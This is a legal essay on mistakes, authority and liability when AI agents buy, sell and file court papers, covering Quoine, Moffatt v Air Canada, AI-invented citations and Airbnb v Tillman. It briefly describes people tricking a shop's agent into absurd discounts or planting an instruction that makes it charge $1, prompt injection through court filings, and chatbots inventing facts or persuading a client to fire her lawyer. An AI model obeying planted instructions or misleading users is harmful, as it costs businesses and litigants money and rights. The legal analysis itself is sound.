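English and Singapore law distinguish a mistake about the terms from a mistake about the surrounding facts. In *Smith v Hughes*, an English case from 1871, a buyer agreed to buy new oats, thinking they were old. The seller could enforce the sale even if he knew of the buyer's mistake, unless he also knew that the buyer thought the contract promised old oats. Singapore courts can also cancel a contract if one side should have known of the other's mistake and behaved unconscionably.

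American law is more flexible. Under the American Law Institute's restatement of contract law, a party can cancel if it was wrong about a basic assumption, the mistake made the deal materially worse for it, and it did not bear the risk of the mistake. The other party must also have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, unless enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. If the shop accidentally listed its $189 headphones at $1.89, it could probably cancel Maya's order, since she would suspect a misplaced decimal point. It probably could not cancel if it had listed them at $149, because she would assume they were on sale.

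### Trades at 250 times the market price

When two programs trade, there may be no human watching to notice a mistake. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counted instead.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of the standing offers that kept trading going. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its trading program, so the program stopped placing new offers to trade ether for bitcoin. By 19 April few offers were left. The exchange's software then wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as possibly unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price.

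The best available price came from B2C2, a trading firm. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the exchange had too few offers to calculate a price. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin. At the market price, it would have received about 12. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued because the exchange's terms made completed trades irreversible.

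Four of the five judges held that the trades were valid contracts. They found no mistake about the terms, since both sides' programs had worked as designed and had produced the price. The two customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, so their position resembled that of the man who bought the wrong oats.

The majority then considered whether B2C2 would have known of a mistake. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always responded to the same input in the same way, so the judges looked at what its programmer, Boonen, knew. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he had set it to exploit such mistakes. Anything he learned between writing the program and the trades would also have counted. But the trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the program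 running and protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. Boonen had not thought anyone was likely to trade at that price, and he learned of the breakdown only after the trades.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let Quoine cancel. He asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Boonen had seen the problem at once, and the next morning he sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords", and did not think people who use them accept every result of an obvious malfunction. He relied on equity, the more flexible part of the law, under which a court can refuse to cancel a deal if cancelling it would hurt an innocent third party.

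The majority's rule makes trades more certain, which matters on an exchange where buyers may resell within seconds. B2C2's software had sold almost a third of the bitcoin elsewhere before Quoine reversed the trades. The rule also makes Quoine bear the loss from its own carelessness. But it favours programmers who give little thought to other people's errors, because a programmer who foresees fewer errors is more likely to keep a windfall from one. Mance's test seems better for ordinary shopping, where a seller can often cancel before shipping the goods.

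The majority's reasoning is also hard to apply to AI agents, which are not deterministic in this sense. The engineers who trained the model behind Maya's agent never thought about headphones. A court could instead look at what the person running the agent knew, which the majority also considered relevant. A reseller who tells his agent to look for misplaced decimal points means to profit from mistakes, even if he never sees a particular order.

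The outcome is less clear if an agent notices a mistake without such an instruction. Suppose it writes in its log that $1.89 is probably an error, then orders 50 pairs, and no human knew about the mistake. UNCITRAL considered a rule for determining what the user of an automated system knows or intends, but left the matter to judges. Judges should treat such a log as evidence that the buyer had reason to know. Otherwise, people could avoid knowledge that would count against them by letting software do the buying.

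### Errors by people and errors by agents

Section 10 of the Uniform Act protects people who make a mistake when dealing with a machine. Suppose Maya orders headphones without her agent and types 10 instead of 1, and the shop's website accepts the order without letting her check it. A human salesperson might have asked whether she really wanted ten pairs. She can cancel the order if she promptly tells the shop about the error, follows its reasonable instructions for returning the headphones, and hasn't used or otherwise benefited from them.

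The shop can't remove this right in its terms, but it can show her a confirmation page. If she has a chance to correct the error and doesn't take it, section 10 gives her no right to cancel.

Maya loses this protection when she has her agent place the order. The rule covers only an error that an individual makes while dealing with *another person's* electronic agent. If her agent misreads her request and orders ten pairs, no individual made the error. If she types 10 into her own agent and it passes the number on correctly, she made the error while dealing with her own software. The rule covers neither case, whether the shop uses a human or a machine.

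Another part of section 10 can help when both sides use machines, but only if they have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. They might agree, for example, that both agents must check each quantity against the customer's signed instruction. If Maya's side follows the procedure and the shop's agent skips a check that would have revealed the error, Maya can cancel. Few shoppers will negotiate such an agreement, but a marketplace could put one in its rules. Without one, Maya has to rely on the general law of mistake, and a court would face the same problem as in *Quoine* of deciding who knew what.

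The Act's comments treat an error by an electronic agent as a system error. Leaving the risk with the user makes sense for a company that can test its purchasing software, but less sense for a consumer who can't inspect hers. Legislators could extend section 10 to consumers' agents and keep its other conditions. A shop could then protect itself by requiring Maya herself to confirm the order. This would slow down some purchases, so it would suit large or unusual orders better than routine ones such as headphones.

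### The airline that disowned its chatbot

Businesses have also tried to escape responsibility for their software. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the discount.

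In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the C$1,630.36 paid for the tickets and their price with the discount.

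Moffatt won even though both sides accepted that the advice came from software. Knowing this did not make it unreasonable for Moffatt to believe a plausible answer. But the ruling was about whether Air Canada had carelessly misinformed Moffatt, not whether the chatbot had made a contract. Air Canada also failed to produce the terms it relied on, so the case doesn't show whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected it.

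A German court took a similar view in June 2026 when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026) recounts that the court rejected the defences that users can check the answers themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes regulators and insurers also making businesses pay for false information their chatbots make up. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused harm autonomously, but the law doesn't divide the loss between them. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes that question as still wide open.

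### Headphones for $1

These decisions don't mean a shop must honour everything its agent agrees to. Suppose a customer, Tom, gets the shop's agent to sell him the $189 headphones for $1. Employees tricked Anthropic's shop agent into similar deals in Project Vend.

If Tom had made this deal with a human salesperson, the shop could say that the salesperson had no authority to offer such a price. The shop couldn't rely on secret instructions to the salesperson, because apparent authority depends on how the shop's own conduct looks to Tom. By letting an agent quote prices on its website, the shop suggests that the agent can give ordinary discounts, but not that it can practically give headphones away. The agent's assurance that it has permission wouldn't help Tom, because authority has to come from the shop.

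If courts treat the agent as a tool, apparent authority does not strictly apply. The $1 offer is then the shop's own, and the shop needs other grounds, such as mistake, to cancel the sale. What Tom could reasonably believe matters under either approach, but Tom would have to prove a salesperson's authority, whereas the shop would have to prove a mistake.

The table shows the probable results under general American principles if the agent is a tool and the shop's terms don't settle the matter. Many shops' terms do settle it, by making an order binding only when the goods ship.

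| What Tom does | The shop's best argument | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Haggles honestly and gets a price of $150 | None | The sale stands |
| Asks for a price of $1, and the agent agrees | Mistake, because Tom had reason to know | The shop can cancel |
| Falsely claims that a manager approved $1 | Fraud | The shop can cancel and claim any losses |
| Plants an instruction that makes the agent charge $1 | Mistake, perhaps also computer misuse | The shop can cancel, but a hacking claim is uncertain |

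Prices in between are harder to judge. Half-price sales are common, so Tom could reasonably believe an offer of $95 was genuine, and the shop would probably have to honour it even at a loss. Tom also doesn't have to warn the shop that its agent is a poor negotiator.

Article 8 of the Model Law might help a shop less than it seems to. The shop has to show that it could not reasonably have expected the $1 sale. Tom could argue that any shop should expect such a sale, now that experiments have shown how easily people can talk agents into absurd discounts. A court could answer that the shop expected occasional errors but not this particular sale. The guide supports that answer, since it focuses on the particular action and mentions deals that a party would never have made had it known of the action. But Tom's argument will get stronger as agents' weaknesses become better known.

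Fraud traditionally requires somebody to believe a lie, and a machine may not believe anything. Britain's Fraud Act 2006 avoids this problem by covering false statements submitted to a system that responds without human intervention. In an American contract dispute, a court could reasonably hold that the shop relied on Tom's lie through its software. A planted command such as "set the price to $1" is harder to call a lie because it doesn't state a fact, so mistake is the simpler argument.

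Computer-misuse law is a poor fit for most of these tricks. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse access they have. The shop invites Tom to type in its chat window, so a dishonest message there may not be hacking. The shop would have a better case if Tom's instruction made the agent open other customers' records. Courts have reason to be careful, because a broad reading of the law could make aggressive haggling a crime.

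If Tom already has the headphones, the shop can cancel the sale, refund his $1 and demand them back. But if he has sold them to someone who paid a fair price and didn't know about the trick, that buyer can usually keep them, and the shop has to pursue Tom for the money.

### What declaring an agent should change

Maya could benefit from declaring that her agent is an AI, because this puts the shop on notice. Suppose the agent orders 12 identical pairs within a minute. The shop might assume that a person placing these orders was buying for an office, but if it knows that software placed them, it has more reason to suspect a repeated order. It could then ask Maya before it ships $2,268 worth of headphones. If it doesn't ask, she has a stronger argument that it should have known of the mistake.

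But the declaration shouldn't let her cancel every order she regrets. Otherwise, she could buy at $189, then call the order an AI error and buy again if the price fell to $150 a week later. Shops would then charge declared agents more or refuse them, as many websites already do. A shop may know that AI agents sometimes make mistakes, but it can't infer from this that a particular order for one pair at the listed price is wrong.

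Maya's choice to delegate is a reason to hold her to ordinary orders, but not to give her less protection for disclosing that her agent is an AI. One could argue for less protection because she chose an unreliable tool and didn't review its work, and the majority in *Quoine* reasoned similarly about traders who had not bargained for a right to review their programs' deals. But Maya takes the same risk if her agent poses as a human. If anything, a principal whose agent hides what it is should have less protection, because she has deprived the shop of a warning sign.

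A signed mandate that the shop has seen protects her much better than a declaration, as it does in a credit card dispute. But her agent should show it only after the shop has fixed its price, so that the shop can't base the price on her limit.

An agent's declaration that it is an AI should matter most when a shop uses that information against the customer. Suppose the shop discovers that agents often overlook a ticked box for its $20 warranty, so it shows the box only to declared agents. The shop causes the mistake and profits from it, so Maya should be able to cancel the warranty. She would have a good case even under the majority's rule in *Quoine*, because the checkout's designer intended to exploit a mistake about what she was buying.

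## Courts and filings prepared or sent by AI agents

Unlike a shop, which can turn an AI agent away, a court generally can't refuse a lawsuit just because software wrote it. Suppose Maya sues the shop that charged her $350, and her agent drafts the complaint. The court has to read it, the shop has to answer it, and both need to know who is responsible for its contents. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) points out that US federal courts cannot decline cases wholesale, and only Congress can create more permanent federal judgeships. A court therefore has to control AI-made filings mostly through what it requires of the person who files them.

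### From the login to the sanction

In federal court, lawyers file through an online account, and courts treat the login and password as the lawyer's signature, according to *File a Case*, a page from PACER, the federal courts' electronic records service. People without lawyers can file electronically only where a court order or local rule allows it. Federal courts would rarely hear a dispute as small as $350, but many state courts have similar safeguards.

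In 2025 the federal courts announced a second login step, such as a one-time code from an app. First Legal's *Top Tip* says this practically prevents people from sharing accounts, but it also notes that users can display the secret the app uses to generate codes. A user could probably let an agent log in by giving it that secret and the password.

Each filing also needs a signature. The US District Court for the Northern District of California requires the signature to be that of the lawyer or self-represented litigant, not that of an assistant or agent, and presumes that whoever files a document electronically has signed it. If Maya's agent filed a document through her account, the court would presume that Maya had signed it.

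Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whoever signs a court filing vouches for its contents. After a reasonable inquiry, the signer must believe that the filing has no improper purpose, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the claims, and that there is evidence for the facts or likely will be. The Tennessee courts' *Rule 11.02* imposes similar duties on both lawyers and unrepresented people.

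In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), the US Supreme Court held a company that had signed court papers to an objective standard of reasonable inquiry, so sincerely believing the papers was not enough. The company had accused a competitor of copying ten false entries that it had planted in its own directories. A judge's clerk spent an hour on the phone and found that nine of the ten weren't false. By the same standard, if a quick search would have shown that a court decision in Maya's filing was invented, she couldn't defend citing it by saying that she trusted her agent.

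Judges can punish a breach with fines, an order to pay the opponent's costs or a referral for professional discipline, but they do so unevenly. Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs for AI-generated errors. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* reports that the Seventh Circuit only reminded a lawyer to be careful after what a dissenting judge called an astonishing number of erroneous and even hallucinated citations. Richmond (2025) argues in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign without thinking about what their signature means.

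### Invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, usually a citation to a case that doesn't exist. On 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them from the United States. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, counted 885 US decisions about people without lawyers (59%) and 587 about lawyers (39%). Decisions about lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

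These figures don't show that people without lawyers make the mistake more often, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group submits. The database also misses any invented citation that no judge noticed. Many of the decisions are only warnings. Vaquill AI found a financial penalty or costs award in 158 of the 587 decisions about lawyers, with a median of $3,000.

Courts outside the United States have the same problem. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) cites a count by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism of at least 25 cases in England and Wales this year involving undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had made up and attributed to a senior judge.

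A court may never find out whether AI was to blame. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found citations to two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal. The lawyer admitted she hadn't checked enough, but said she had not used generative AI to write that part and couldn't explain where the cases came from. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that the court removed the citations and the arguments based on them and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. The court didn't need to know where the citations came from, because lawyers must verify them whether or not they use AI.

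### More lawsuits without lawyers

For two decades, people without lawyers brought about 11% of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. Shah and Levy found that the share reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. That was 41,490 cases, nearly double the average before AI, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar rise, while the number of cases lawyers filed fell by about 3%.

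Neither study can prove that AI caused the increase, because everyone got access to the tools at the same time, so there is no comparison group. But AI probably played a part, since Shah and Levy found growth in areas such as consumer credit and civil rights, where the main task is to write a clear account of what happened, and almost none in patent or securities cases.

They also ran an AI detector on a sample of 1,600 complaints, and it flagged 1% from 2023 and 18% from early 2026. Because it flagged only one of about 800 complaints from before the AI period, few of the 18% are probably false alarms, though it may have missed many others. Stanford researchers found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* gives the same share for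 San Francisco and notes that the figures leave out debt collection. The exact shares are uncertain. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

Courts' workload has grown faster than the number of cases. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, which record each motion, response, order or hearing, in the first 180 days of cases brought without a lawyer. By mid-2025 the total per court was 158% above its average before AI. If the number of cases roughly doubled, each case generated about 30% more entries than before.

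AI-generated lawsuits also make work for the opposing side. In *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026), lawyers for mortgage companies say that recent suits by people without lawyers contain fabricated citations and arguments that courts have already rejected. But *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) reports that Judge Braswell and many colleagues find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on, even if there are more of them.

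AI hasn't clearly helped these plaintiffs win. Cohen-Sasson compared complaints that showed signs of AI drafting with other complaints written without a court form. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the AI-style complaints and 53.6% of the others. The AI-style complaints cited far more authorities, but they also came more often from people who had not appeared in the data before. AI may have made these complaints worse, or it may have helped people file weak cases they would otherwise have given up on.

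### Courts that ask about AI and courts that don't

Some judges have required filers to disclose their use of AI. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers and self-represented people to certify either that they would not use generative AI for drafting or that a human would check what it wrote. He reasoned that AI makes things up and is not bound by a lawyer's oath. Canada's Federal Court requires a declaration in documents that contain AI-generated content, and has promised that a declaration will not by itself count against the filer.

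The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a rule much like Starr's. Filers would have had to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked its text for accuracy (eDiscovery Today, *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad*, 2026). The court declined to adopt the rule in 2024 and reminded lawyers that they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings, and that using AI would be no excuse. The Illinois Supreme Court also decided that filers should not have to disclose AI use, as long as they meet existing legal and ethical standards.

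The Ninth Circuit chose a narrower measure in *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026). It fined two lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and required their firm to provide AI certifications for two years. This puts the extra burden on people who have already failed to check rather than on everyone who admits to using AI.

Compliance with general disclosure rules is hard to measure, because a court would have to know who used AI without disclosing it. *State v. Smith* shows how difficult that can be to find out, even after a court has found fake citations.

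There is a little evidence that judges may be more lenient with lawyers who are candid after an error. In *Lnu*, the court wrote that lesser sanctions might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they corrected their filing. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. Neither case shows whether a judge reads an error-free brief more sceptically when its first page mentions AI.

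### Agents that file, answer or settle alone

When Maya asks an agent for a draft, reads it and files it herself, her signature means what it always has. It means much less if the agent reads the court's emails, writes a reply and files it through her account while she sleeps. Under federal Rule 5(d)(3), as published by CustomsMobile, a filing made through her account with her name on it counts as her signature if she authorised it. It is unclear from the rule whether she must approve the specific document or can just tell the agent to handle the case. Even if a general instruction is enough, she can hardly have made the reasonable inquiry that Rule 11 requires if she hasn't read the filing.

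No prominent court rule or ruling yet deals with an agent that files, answers notices or settles entirely by itself, though a local order may. The closest ruling is *Airbnb v. Tillman*, which a federal court in Kansas issued on 2 December 2026. Alan Tillman, who was defending himself in a trademark case, used ChatGPT to help draft "pretty much every document" (Robinson 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). He also let Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, open a folder on his computer that contained Airbnb's confidential files.

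In litigation between Tillman and Airbnb, a court order required either side to certify several safeguards in writing before submitting confidential files to an AI tool, including that it could delete the files from the tool afterwards. Tillman gave an AI agent access to such files without certifying anything. He argued that he hadn't uploaded them because they stayed on his drive, but Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving the agent access was the same as submitting them. She barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and made him pay Airbnb's expenses for its sanctions motion. She refused to ban AI from the rest of the case or to strike the filings he had written using AI.

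Wieland restricted what the agent could read and held Tillman responsible for it. The same approach would work for an agent that handles court notices. The US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Rhode Island warns in *Third-Party Services and Access to Case Information and Documents in ECF* that sharing a login with an outside service, or having notices sent to it, can expose sealed documents in breach of a court order. An opponent could also put a prompt injection in filings that the agent reads.

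A settlement is a contract, so the rules for deals made by machines could bind Maya to one that her agent accepted. American professional rules require a lawyer to leave the decision to settle to the client, and an agent should do the same. Bad advice about a settlement can also harm the other side. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that an insurer sued OpenAI for practising law without a licence, alleging that ChatGPT persuaded a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had settled.

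Courts have a better reason to require disclosure when software answers court notices than when it only drafts documents. If a judge knows that software answers Maya's notices, he can send an important deadline to her directly or ask her to confirm a settlement. Knowing that she used AI to draft a letter is much less useful to him.

### Extra checks for those who disclose

A court could require people who disclose AI drafting to attach copies of every case they cite. This would protect opponents, who otherwise have to search for decisions that may not exist. If an opponent's lawyer charges $400 an hour and spends 15 minutes looking for each of 20 invented cases, the search costs the opponent $2,000. The requirement might also stop the filer from citing invented cases and being fined for it.

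But the requirement would apply only to people who admitted using AI. Someone who used the same tool and said nothing would avoid the work. Filers would therefore have a reason to hide their AI use, as shopping agents do when websites refuse them. The people who stayed silent might also be the ones who had checked least.

The burden would be heaviest for people who can't afford a lawyer. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), is not surprised that they depend on cheap AI tools, but calls it a scandal that the tools have failed so many of them. A law firm can pay for a legal database and an assistant to collect the copies, while Maya might have to collect them herself after work, without a subscription. It is still fair to require her to check that her cases exist, because an invented one hurts both her and the shop, but the court should make checking easy.

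Using AI detectors to catch people who don't disclose using AI would make things worse. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites research in which detectors disproportionately flagged the writing of non-native English speakers. It also cites a study in which paraphrasing AI text cut detection from 70.3% to 4.6%. A court relying on detectors could therefore question an honest immigrant about a complaint she wrote herself while missing people who know how to disguise AI text.

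### Checks on every filing

Automatic citation checks avoid this problem because they don't depend on who or what wrote the filing. The non-profit Free Law Project offers a free service that compares the citations in a document with more than 18 million in its database and flags any it can't find. A court could run such a check when someone uploads a document, and show Maya the doubtful citations before she signs. In *State v. Smith*, a check like this would probably have caught both fictitious cases without anyone having to establish whether the lawyer used AI.

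A citation missing from a database may still be real, because no database is complete. Suppose 100 of 10,000 citations are invented and the check flags them all, but it fails to find 2% of the 9,900 real ones. It would then flag 298 citations, two thirds of them genuine. The court should therefore ask for a copy of the case rather than reject the filing. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions a similar proposal by Shay Elbaum to have both lawyers and self-represented people attach any unpublished case they cite.

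Whether a cited case exists is also the easiest thing to check. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, explains that looking up a case doesn't show whether it supports the point a filer cites it for. That takes a careful reader, and a separate tool has to show whether a later court has overturned the case. She also cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that their client didn't need to give up. A citation check wouldn't catch such a concession, so it would protect neither the client nor the court.

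It also doesn't help with invented or embellished facts. In one of the English cases, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of a mother's interviews and asked for a victim statement that would make the judge weep and secure the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal left the four-year sentence in place, but said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. The statement could mislead the court without containing any false citations, and only someone who knew what the mother had said could have corrected it.
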